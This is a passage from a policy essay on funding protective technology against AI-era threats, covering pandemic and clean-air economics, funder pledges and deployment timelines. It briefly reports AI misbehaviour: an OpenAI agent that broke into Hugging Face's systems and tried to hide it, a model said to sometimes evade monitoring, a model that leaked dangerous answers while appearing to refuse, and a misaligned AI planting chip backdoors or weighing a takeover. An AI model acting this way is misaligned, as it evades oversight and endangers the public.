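Even a perfect proof about software assumes that the chip works correctly. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in division, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Chip companies have since made much more use of formal verification, especially for arithmetic. But proving that a design is correct doesn't show that the factory built that design. An attacker who controlled part of the supply chain could add hidden circuits that disable the chip's protections. Few terrorists could do that, but a government might be able to, and so might a misaligned AI that helped run a factory.

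In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang published IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), a method for inspecting finished chips without destroying them. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so the inspector shines that light at the back of a chip and photographs the circuits with a slightly modified digital camera. The image is too coarse to show individual transistors, but it can reveal a large block of circuitry that shouldn't be there. Electronic tests then check the fine detail. Huang reasons that any circuit able to fake the results of those tests would have to be large enough for the camera to see.

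Buterin treats IRIS as a starting point. He wants manufacturers to design critical chips and their production lines to be easy to verify from the start, and expects AI-driven automation to help. He adds that the same technology could help countries check that others are obeying a treaty on AI hardware.

Chips that owners can inspect would take years to reach most equipment. Designing a new chip commonly takes a year or more, and a factory then needs months to make it. IRIS works only when the back of the silicon is exposed, and many chips are enclosed in opaque plastic. Power and water companies would mostly get inspectable chips as they replaced old controllers, many of which won't wear out for another decade.

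## Why does protective technology get too little money?

Many of the defences described so far would cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. A reusable respirator for every essential worker in the United States would cost $1–2 billion, yet governments have ordered hardly any. Whoever buys such protection usually gets only a small share of the benefit, so private buyers spend too little on it. Governments could make up the difference, but they have political reasons to neglect prevention.

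### The filter nobody buys

Suppose a café owner can buy an air filter for $1,000. It would save her $400 in sick leave. Her 30 regular customers would also catch fewer infections, which would be worth $100 to each of them, or $3,000 in total. The filter would produce $3,400 of benefit, but the owner would lose $600 by buying it, so she doesn't.

Her customers could solve the problem by giving her $25 each. She would collect $750 and be $150 better off, and each customer would be $75 better off. However, a customer who gave nothing would breathe the same air and be $100 better off, so each would rather let the others pay. Economists call this free riding. A government could overcome it by imposing a compulsory charge of $25 on each customer and giving her the $750 as a grant.

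The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is worth supplying. You add up what one more unit is worth to each person, and keep adding units until that sum equals the cost of the next one:

marginal benefit to person 1 + marginal benefit to person 2 + … = marginal cost

If a filter cost $1,000, it would be worth buying as long as its total benefit exceeded that amount. A second filter in the café that produced $1,700 of benefit would qualify, but a third that produced $850 would not. Bergstrom (1993) notes in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that this rule assumes taxes don't distort people's behaviour. If raising each dollar of tax did 30 cents of damage to the economy, a filter would have to produce $1,300 of benefit, so the second would still be worth buying.

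### Whose effort counts

The protection from several people's filters adds up, but some kinds of protection depend on one person's effort. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three kinds of public good. Everyone's contributions add together in a total-effort good, only the largest contribution matters in a best-shot good, and only the smallest matters in a weakest-link good. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same distinction to cooperation between countries.

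Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worst for best-shot goods, because one contribution is enough and everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. It is mildest for weakest-link goods, because people who cut corners also reduce their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found the same pattern in experiments.

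Air cleaning is mostly a total-effort good, because each treated building reduces transmission whatever the owners of other buildings do. A subsidy for each unit of clean air would therefore make sense, with a higher rate for crowded rooms.

But the benefit grows unevenly. In the standard epidemic model, a virus with an R0 of 3 eventually infects 94% of people if nobody responds. Cutting transmission by 25% lowers that share to 85%, a 50% cut lowers it to 58%, and a cut of two-thirds stops the epidemic. A government that paid for the 25% cut and saw the results might give up just before the programme became worthwhile. Samuelson's rule can mislead here too, because the marginal benefit rises before it falls.

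Vaccine design is a best-shot good, since one working design can serve the whole world. Sandler (2020), in *COVID-19 and Collective Action*, is more hopeful about such goods than Hirshleifer's theory suggests. Both can be right, because the outcome depends heavily on how unequally countries would benefit. If ten countries would each gain $3 billion from a vaccine that cost $10 billion to design, none would pay for it alone. If one of them would gain $20 billion, it would pay and the other nine would benefit for free.

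The United States has often been that country. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues think the American economy gained many times what the government spent on mRNA research. They expect rich countries to pay for most research on global threats, but research on regional diseases in poorer countries may get too little money. Vaccine design therefore needs a few large funders that each back several teams, as Operation Warp Speed did.

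Disease surveillance combines two types. One laboratory that identifies a new virus can warn everyone, but an outbreak that starts in an unmonitored country can grow until a traveller carries the virus to a country that can sequence it. For the fast virus in earlier sections, a 30-day delay would mean about 660 times as many infections. Michaud finds that most countries have weak surveillance and blames this partly on their failure to act together. Reporting an outbreak can also harm the country that reports it. Many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days after South Africa announced the Omicron variant in 2021. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratories in poorer ones, and perhaps to compensate countries that report early.

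Nobody can force countries to pay for protective technology. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett points out that governments can tax their citizens to supply public goods, but no world government can tax countries. So an international agreement has to give each country its own reason to keep to it.

Network security is often a weakest-link good, because an intruder needs only one unpatched server. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that such a system tends to become less reliable as more people join it. Its security depends on the member with the highest costs relative to benefits, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. He recommends that courts set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage. Liability would not help a small water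 company that cannot afford a security specialist, so the weakest operators need grants as well as rules.

Repairing shared software is closer to a best-shot good, because one PHP patch can protect most of the world's websites. A central fund can pay for the patch, but each website's owner still has to install it.

Varian also models a contest between a defender and an attacker. If the defender has lower costs than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and a moderate defence is enough. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to spend as much as it can. AI models can now break into a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, so adequate security will probably cost more than it used to.

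### Why governments neglect prevention

Governments can tax everyone who benefits from protective technology, so free riding within a country should not stop them from funding it. But their leaders also need votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for national swings, recent damage and the previous vote, and looked at how votes changed within each county as spending changed, so lasting differences between counties could not explain a link between the two.

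Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished the project within one presidential term.

Disaster relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won none. Voters may therefore be rewarding private benefits more than relief itself. If so, a government might get more credit for mailing a respirator to every home than for sequencing sewage.

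The federal government spent more on what won votes. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans about natural disasters and epidemics. A large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention and that officials underestimate how much people want it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which attributes this resistance more to a lack of information than to a lack of personal experience with disasters.

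These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can favour a policy without noticing who paid for it. If Gilens and colleagues are right, publicity could help, and it would be much easier than changing what voters want. But until a politician tries it, the electoral reward for prevention will stay close to zero.

Success is also hard to see. If clean air stops an outbreak after 200 cases, nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died. Similarly, nobody could identify all the failures that the year-2000 computer repairs prevented.

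Protective technology is also hard to fund because elections and budget votes come more often than the disasters it guards against. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 1% chance of starting in any year, a president who pays for vaccine factories has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without such a pandemic starting. Congress usually sets such budgets a year at a time, so a factory held in reserve for 30 years needs 30 renewals. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the factory would have only a 21% chance of keeping its funding for all 30 years.

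In rented buildings, a landlord who installs air filters pays for the equipment, while the tenant's company saves on sick leave. The landlord could raise the rent, but tenants can't see cleaner air and may not believe it is worth the money. A tenant with two years left on the lease also has little reason to improve someone else's building. Portable air filters partly avoid this problem because tenants can take them when they move.

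### How much would prevention be worth?

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that when preparedness spending rose by 1%, later damage fell by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49 million, while the extra spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle, or about $15 in total after they allowed for interest and wear.

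The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the return over a single cycle. The estimate is also an average over past projects, mostly against floods and fires, and the next project might do less good than the best ones already built.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of losses from pandemics. The expected cost to the world averages $712 billion a year in lost lives, economic output and schooling, with deaths accounting for 73% of the total. The paper uses epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often large ones occur relative to small ones, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur overall.

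One proposal is to spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited for a pandemic before investing. The estimated extra cost is $35 billion, after subtracting rent from factories that make other vaccines in the meantime and the savings from building less in an emergency. The estimated extra benefit is $539 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

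Companies won't build this capacity unprompted, because they would receive so little of its value. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6–40, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021.

The gain is most sensitive to a few assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Gain from investing early |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
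| Vaccines prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| Future benefits lose 2% of their value a year, not 4% | $1,045 billion |
| No upper limit on how deadly a pandemic can be | $1,255 billion |

Glennerster and colleagues excluded any pandemic deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu. This limit matters a great deal for attacks using AI, because an engineered pandemic could be worse. They also assumed that pandemics would remain as frequent as in recent years, so any additional risk from AI would increase the value of preparing. However, vaccine factories would help less against a dozen pathogens at once, or against a virus that infected most people before there was a vaccine to manufacture.

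Most of the gain would come over decades. At the historical rate, there is only about a 3% chance of a COVID-scale pandemic within three years, so the case for hurrying depends on how much AI raises that chance.

Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by running a proportionate programme alone. If costs scale with population, the programme would cost only about $2.5 billion upfront and $200 million a year. Free riding by other countries therefore can't fully explain why the United States hasn't built this capacity, and domestic politics seems a better explanation.

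The estimates for clean air are much rougher. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities value a 1% cut in the risk of a COVID-scale pandemic at $100 billion, which they call conservative. That is 1% of $10 trillion, a plausible cost for such a pandemic, so they appear to treat the pandemic as certain. On that basis, their $120–420 billion programme for American public buildings would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1.2–4.2%.

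If the pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and the equipment lasts 20 years, the chance of a pandemic in that time is about 18%. A 1% cut in that risk is worth only $18 billion, so the programme would have to cut the risk by 7–23% to break even. That still seems achievable if clean air halves transmission, but not if the small effects in the trials are typical. Fewer colds and less flu would improve the return in every year without a pandemic.

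### What governments paid for after 2020

In September 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing well over a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed a $65.3 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic. The largest share, about $24 billion, was for vaccines. The whole plan would have cost about 1.4% of the $4.6 trillion that Congress had approved for COVID-19 relief.

| Proposal | Cost per year | What followed |
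|---|---|---|
| White House plan, September 2021: $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | $6.5–9.3 billion | Congress did not fund it as a programme |
| President Biden's budget request, March 2022: $88.2 billion over 5 years | $17.6 billion | Congress did not approve it |
| Estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank of the extra international funding needed, 2022 | $10.5 billion | The new Pandemic Fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds |

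The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. These countries are the most likely to be the weakest links in pandemic prevention, but the fund's first two funding rounds together provided less than a tenth of one year's estimated need.

Governments did put some money into preparedness. In 2023 the American government put $5 billion of unspent pandemic funds into better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. In 2024 Congress gave about $2.8 billion to the three main programmes that develop and stockpile medicines, vaccines and equipment for emergencies. The European Union set aside €6 billion over 2022–27 for its new health emergency authority.

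In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, though a court blocked the cuts in states that sued. In May it cancelled awards of about $766 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu strains, and three months later it ended the mRNA research projects described earlier. The White House also asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget roughly in half for 2026. Congress kept most of the money, but the request shows that each new budget can put a long-term programme at risk.

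The United States formally left the WHO in January 2026, which made it harder to share the cost of disease surveillance with other countries. The CDC's 2027 request for Biothreat Radar comes to about 13 cents per American.

### When spending less or waiting makes sense

Some protection should not need public money. Suppose 25 employees each lose four days a year to respiratory infections, and each lost day costs their employer $250. The total is $25,000 a year, so air cleaning that costs $1,000 a year would pay for itself if it prevented 4% of those lost days. Purifiers in the Milan classrooms cut absences by 12.5%. An employer who could expect a similar reduction needs reliable evidence and a certified product more than a subsidy. The government could then spend its money on schools and care homes, where most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the equipment.

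Governments can also waste money on preparedness. The United States paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory ready for emergencies, but in 2021 contamination there ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics, which would help show whether the factories still work.

Spending on protection can still be worthwhile when what it buys is never used. About 70% of vaccine programmes fail in clinical trials, so a government that backs several should expect to lose money on most of them. A factory that stands idle is still useful insurance, provided it works and isn't contaminated.

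For uncertain technologies such as far-UVC lamps, it may be better to run trials before buying them at scale. Two lamps in every American public classroom would cost about $2.5 billion, while 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that a field trial of germicidal light would cost $20 million. If there is a 50% chance that the lamps don't work well in practice, buying them immediately would waste $1.25 billion on average.

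But the classrooms would be unprotected during a two-year trial. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of starting each year, and that working lamps would prevent 1% of the damage. The expected cost of waiting is 50% × 2% × 1% × $10 trillion, or $1 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If AI doubled the yearly risk, waiting would cost $2 billion and buying immediately would be better. A government unsure of the risk could order lamps for hospitals and care homes during the trial, which would also help keep the struggling suppliers in business.

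## Who is paying now, and which ways of paying work fastest?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, foundations and the British government announced billions of dollars for protection against the risks of AI. Very little of this pays for installing filters or storing respirators. Much of it is money to be spent later or access to AI models, and a school can't use AI model credits to pay an electrician.

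### What funders have promised

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, has promised the most money. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. Two months later, Associated Press (2025) reported that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away.

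Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, left AI research in March 2026 to run the resilience programme. On 1 June he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He expected it to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year and the full $25 billion "in the years ahead". The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The technologies it wants to strengthen include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.

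Zaremba did not name the recipients. SecureBio seems to be the only biosecurity group publicly known to have received a resilience grant. Its $17.2 million for faster detection may or may not come out of the $130 million. The Foundation has been more specific about disease research. In April, it announced $100 million for work on Alzheimer's disease (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for scientific datasets.

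OpenAI has promised $1 billion of in-kind support for cybersecurity. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers subsidised access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships. American water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and non-profits get priority, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). If the full amount were divided equally among the country's 50,000 community water systems, each would get $20,000 worth of support. A small utility with no security specialist might gain more from the training and technical support than from the model, because somebody still has to install the fixes.

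Companies can at least offer this kind of help quickly. Twenty days after the announcement, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to the same tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

OpenAI's programme for biology is similar. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted groups sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and help launching what they build. One early user, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) called on governments to pay for testing, modernise their purchasing and support manufacturing. OpenAI is therefore helping mainly with research and leaving most of the later stages of deployment to governments.

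Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab combines public money with company credits. It will work first on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government gave no start date or spending period for its £100 million, so the lab's first-year spending is unknown.

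Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* includes physical protection. The funder supports ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respirators for critical workers, and invites proposals for cheap air disinfection. It has paid for some work on germicidal ultraviolet and metagenomic sequencing, but both are outside its core priorities. Blueprint Biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving also supports, will divide up to $5 million among several teams working on better detection methods, and strongly prefers projects that produce results within 12 months. Blueprint is also giving about $1 million to researchers testing far-UVC, according to UNMC.

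Buterin's own fund, Balvi, began with about $100 million from cryptocurrency that he had donated to Covid relief in India and that the relief group returned in 2022. Its largest known grants paid for research, including work on airborne disease at the University of Maryland ($9.4 million) and the University of California, San Diego ($15 million). In January 2026 he set aside another 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open technology, including secure hardware.

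| Commitment | Amount | Form | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, first resilience grants | Over $130 million | Cash grants | Four fields, most recipients unnamed |
| OpenAI, cyber defence | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | No sum given | Sponsored access and support | Research and software |
| British government, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money | Research on detection and medicines |
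| OpenAI and Anthropic, same lab | Up to £200 million | Credits, access and support | The same research |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $100 million expected | Cash grants | Research, policy, training and some stockpiling |
| Blueprint Biosecurity, detection | Up to $5 million | Cash grants | Research methods |

### How much could the cash buy?

The cash in the table totals roughly $360 million, at $1.30 to the pound. This excludes Blueprint's grants because Coefficient Giving may have partly funded them. The earlier estimate for improving the air in American public buildings was $120–420 billion, so the cash would cover 0.1–0.3% of that. Even the OpenAI Foundation's entire $25 billion would cover 6–21%.

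These funders could afford cheaper defences. *The four pillars* estimates that 30 million reusable respirators would cost less than $500 million, so $360 million would buy most of them. Two far-UVC lamps for every American public classroom would cost $2.5 billion, a tenth of the Foundation's pledge. Charities can't refit a country's buildings, but they could stockpile respirators and pay for the trials that governments want to see before buying lamps.

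Funders are currently paying for little physical deployment. The known spending is mainly on ProEquip's stockpiling work, for which Coefficient Giving gives no figure, and the part of SecureBio's grant that pays to collect and sequence more samples. None of this spending clearly pays for installing air cleaning on a large scale.

Credits are also worth less than their face value. Suppose a laboratory receives £100 million in credits but would have spent only £30 million on AI. The credits free up £30 million for equipment and staff, but the other £70 million can only go towards AI work the laboratory wouldn't otherwise have paid for. Credits are most useful where computing power is the main constraint, such as in searching for software flaws or analysing genetic sequences.

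### Should AI companies pay for defences against AI?

OpenAI announced its $1 billion for cyber defence on the day it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, a model it said could at times try to evade human monitoring. During a test in July, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hide what it had done. Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI is paying to reduce a danger it is helping to create, and that the announcement makes the company look more responsible than it is.

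The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company working on defences against biological weapons made with AI. OpenAI may therefore also profit from the danger of such weapons. Subsidised access can likewise turn utilities into paying customers once the subsidy ends.

A more serious worry is that the money will make recipients less willing to criticise the donor. SecureBio has a separate division that tests AI models for biological risks, and companies, including OpenAI, usually pay for those tests. SecureBio says this division has its own leaders and budget, and that the Foundation's grant can fund only detection and doesn't limit what SecureBio's staff publish.

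SecureBio's record so far supports this. In April 2026, while the Foundation was still considering the grant, the testing division criticised GPT-5.5's safeguards. The model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then revealed the answer by solving a closely related problem. However, outsiders would find it much harder to notice such reports gradually softening than to notice that one had been suppressed.

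Better defences might also make companies feel safe enough to relax their own safeguards. This effect is probably small for now, since a three-day warning system would not save the people infected before the alarm. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to keep their safeguards. The effect would become a bigger problem if politicians accepted grants as a substitute for regulation.

Zaremba told Heath that there is "no way to align fire" or electricity, so people must be resilient to the outcomes. Heath thinks this language presents AI's advance as inevitable. The comparison also leaves out part of the history Zaremba himself describes. Electricity became safer partly because insulated wires and electrical codes changed the product and what companies were allowed to install.

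The best reply to these objections is that defenders need money and access now, whoever provides them. If OpenAI stopped work tomorrow, other companies would keep building capable models, and SecureBio would still need to buy sequencing materials. A sensor works equally well whether OpenAI or a government pays for it. That is a good reason to accept money that leaves the recipient free to criticise the donor, but not to let the donor decide which defences get built.

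A levy would take that decision away from the companies. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the United States charged oil companies five cents a barrel for a fund to clean up spills. A levy of 1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year. An independent body could spend that money on respirators as well as software. But legislators would have to approve the levy first, so it might raise little within a year.

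### Buying what already exists

Once the money is available, buying finished products is usually the quickest way to use it. Other methods are better for products that don't exist yet or for buildings the funder doesn't own. The cases below aren't strictly comparable, because posting a test is much easier than inventing one.

| Way of paying | Case | Time from decision to delivery |
|---|---|---|
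| Direct procurement | Free COVID-19 tests for American homes | About 5 weeks to the first deliveries |
| Advance purchase commitment | Pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries | Almost 4 years |
| Prize | A British prize for a test to guide antibiotic use | 10 years |
| Tax credit | American home energy improvements | 4.5 months until the larger credit applied |
| Building mandate | Sprinklers in New Jersey student dormitories | 4 years allowed |
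| Insurance requirement | New cyber insurance terms at Lloyd's of London | 7.5 months for the first policies, 19.5 for all |
| Quadratic funding | Gitcoin's spring 2020 round | About 2 weeks of donations, then payment |
| Retrospective funding | Optimism's first round | About half a year from proposal to payment |

In December 2021 President Biden announced that the government would buy 500 million rapid tests, and the postal service began delivering them in late January. The tests already existed, the factories were running and every household had an address. Respirators and portable air filters could meet the same conditions, but only in the quantities factories can make. A charity could place the first order without waiting for Congress.

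Grants can be just as fast if the funder wants them to be. In April 2020 a private programme called Fast Grants promised scientists working on COVID-19 a decision within 48 hours. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals was slower, allowing about seven weeks for a first answer and another one to two months to investigate the chosen projects. SecureBio's grant came more than a year after its first conversations with people who later joined the OpenAI Foundation. When there may be only a year to prepare, a delay that long could use up all of it.

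### Paying for products that don't exist yet

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product if somebody makes one that meets agreed standards. This could help the struggling suppliers of far-UVC lamps. Suppose a company must spend $50 million on a factory, and there is a 50% chance that its lamp will pass the required safety and effectiveness tests. If the company earns $100 on each lamp, it needs a promise to buy at least 1 million lamps to break even on average:

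50% × 1 million × $100 = $50 million

The buyer pays nothing for lamps that fail. But a nearly bankrupt company may not be able to borrow $50 million against a conditional promise, so it might need part of the money in advance.

Negotiating the promise can also take years. In February 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. The legal agreements took more than two years to come into force, and the first children received the vaccine in December 2010. Operation Warp Speed's order from Pfizer led to vaccinations in less than five months, because the United States could sign its contract without waiting for other funders to agree and Pfizer was already running trials.

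Prizes work best when nobody knows who will solve a problem. In 2014 Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors prescribe the right antibiotic. A Swedish company won it in 2024 with a test for urinary infections that gives a result in under an hour. A prize might produce a cheap, accurate ozone monitor for rooms with far-UVC lamps, but it wouldn't pay anyone to install the monitors.

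### Getting owners to act

Tax credits let building owners decide whether to make an improvement. In August 2022 Congress increased the credit for home energy improvements to 30% of the cost, up to a limit, starting in January 2023. More than 2 million households claimed it for that first year. In 2025 Congress voted to end the credit after December of that year.

A credit of that size might not be enough for air filters. The café owner in the previous section got $400 in benefits from a $1,000 filter. With a 30% credit she would pay $700 and lose $300. She would buy it only if the credit reached 60%, which would lower her price to $400. A smaller credit would go mostly to people who would have bought filters anyway. Public schools and many non-profits pay no income tax, so they need grants or cash payments instead.

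A mandate forces owners to act, and it works best when they can afford to comply and the deadline is credible. After a fire killed three students at Seton Hall University in January 2000, New Jersey passed a law that July giving colleges four years to install sprinklers in their dormitories. The state also offered loans.

California had less success with its hospitals. A 1994 law gave them until 2008 to deal with buildings at risk of collapsing in an earthquake, but many needed extensions because the work was expensive and disruptive. An order to put portable filters in classrooms could therefore work within months if the government also paid for them, while an order to replace ventilation systems would probably face the same delays.

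Insurers can also require protection. From about 2021, many refused to sell cyber insurance to companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Most policies last a year, so a new condition can reach nearly every customer within about a year.

But insurers have reason to demand protection only against losses they would have to pay for. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, the American insurance industry introduced a standard exclusion for business losses caused by viruses, so many property insurers would gain little from cleaner air. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from new and renewed policies, starting in March 2023. Insurance can therefore improve defences against ordinary criminals, but insurers have little reason to prepare for an AI takeover.

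### Quadratic and retrospective funding

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018 as a way to pay for public goods that many people want a little. People donate to the projects they value, and a matching fund tops up the donations. To find a project's total funding, take the square root of each person's donation, add the roots together and square the result:

total funding = (√donation 1 + √donation 2 + …)²

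Suppose 100 neighbours each give $1 towards air filters for a library. The square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the library gets the square of that sum, $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. If one company gives $100 for a filter in its own lobby, the square root is 10, so the total is $100 and the fund adds nothing.

The formula is designed to overcome free riding. At the library, a small increase in any one neighbour's donation raises total funding by about $100 per extra dollar donated, so giving more is worthwhile for that neighbour as long as each extra dollar of funding is worth at least one cent to them. When it is worth exactly one cent to each of the 100 neighbours, their combined benefit is $1, which equals the cost, as Samuelson's rule requires. This calculation leaves out the cost of raising the matching money.

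Collusion can defeat the system. If the company splits its $100 among 100 fake accounts, it also qualifies for a match of $9,900. If the fund has only $9,900 to share, the library's match falls to $4,950 and the company gets the other half. Identity checks can catch fake accounts, but they can't stop the company from giving 100 real employees $1 each to donate. Buterin later suggested reducing the match when the same people keep supporting the same projects. That makes collusion less profitable, but it also reduces the match for neighbours who independently support the same projects.

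Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019. In spring 2020 it divided $250,000 of matching money among technology, media and public health. The method suits small projects whose users know their value, such as maintaining a shared software library or testing home-made filters. It is a poor way to buy 30 million identical respirators, because a government that has decided to buy them doesn't need a vote on what to fund.

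Retrospective funding pays projects after they have proved useful, because it is easier to judge what has worked than to predict what will. Optimism, a company building on Ethereum, proposed the idea with Buterin's help in July 2021. It paid quickly because the work was already done, splitting $1 million among 58 projects by about the end of that year.

Builders of physical defences would have to raise money before they earned any reward. Investors might lend it in return for part of the reward, but they would have to trust that someone would pay. A reward for stopping a pandemic would be especially hard to judge, because a successful defence might leave no outbreak to measure. If the defence failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to pay. Funders could avoid both problems by rewarding results they can check before an attack, such as the number of working respirators in hospitals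 or the time a laboratory takes to find a harmless test sequence in sewage.

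## Can AI speed up defence as much as it speeds up attack?

Even a fully funded defence takes time to research, approve, make and install. AI could shorten some of those stages far more than others. It could also help attackers, who have fewer stages to complete.

### Why faster research saves so little time

Suppose a new defence needs 12 months each for research, approval and manufacturing, and 24 months for installation, which is 60 months in total. If AI makes research ten times faster, that stage takes 1.2 months and the total falls to about 49 months. If AI also halves the time for approval and manufacturing, the total is about 37 months, still longer than the medium window of three years.

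The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. If a share f of a job becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Research takes up 12 of the 60 months, so making it ten times faster would cut the whole deployment to 49.2 months, which is 1.22 times as fast. Even instant research would leave 48 months.

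Installation alone takes 24 months, so it would have to be much faster to reach the 12-month target. One way to meet the target is to make research ten times faster, approval and manufacturing four times faster, and installation five times faster. Overlapping the stages, as Operation Warp Speed did, makes the target easier to meet. If research, approval and manufacturing all ran at once and took 6 months together, installation would have to be four times faster, but some factories would make equipment that regulators later reject.

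Amdahl's law treats the stages as separate, so it doesn't account for how AI-assisted research can remove work from later stages. The far-UVC lamp that plugs into a socket, for example, needs no electrician. If AI-assisted research produced a design that cut installation from 24 months to 6, the 37-month deployment would take 19. When time is short, it may be better to use AI to make a product easier to install than to make it more powerful.

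### Attackers have physical work to do as well

A terrorist group doesn't need a regulator's approval or access to millions of buildings. Suppose it needs 12 months to design a weapon, 6 to obtain materials and equipment, and 6 to produce and test it. Making design ten times faster cuts the total from 24 months to about 13, a speed-up of 1.8 times, compared with 1.22 for the defenders. These durations are invented, but thinking probably does make up a larger share of an attacker's work than of a defender's.

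The remaining physical work is difficult. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines and apparently infected nobody. A capable AI might have pointed out the mistake. Even if AI doesn't speed up the physical stages of an attack, it can therefore help by preventing errors.

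Small improvements in reliability compound over the steps of an attack. If an attack has five steps and a group has a 60% chance of completing each, the attack has an 8% chance of succeeding. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the attack has a 33% chance. More groups might also try. With ten independent attempts at the original 8%, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than half.

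Defenders can use the same arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that hackers commonly have to complete several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect them. In the example, monitoring that brought the attacker's chance of success at each step back down to 60% would cancel out AI's help.

A terrorist group can also try again after a failure, if the police don't catch it. A misaligned AI has more to lose, because a failed takeover might lead people to shut it down. It would also struggle to rehearse a takeover at full scale without anyone noticing.

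### How many gaps does an attacker need?

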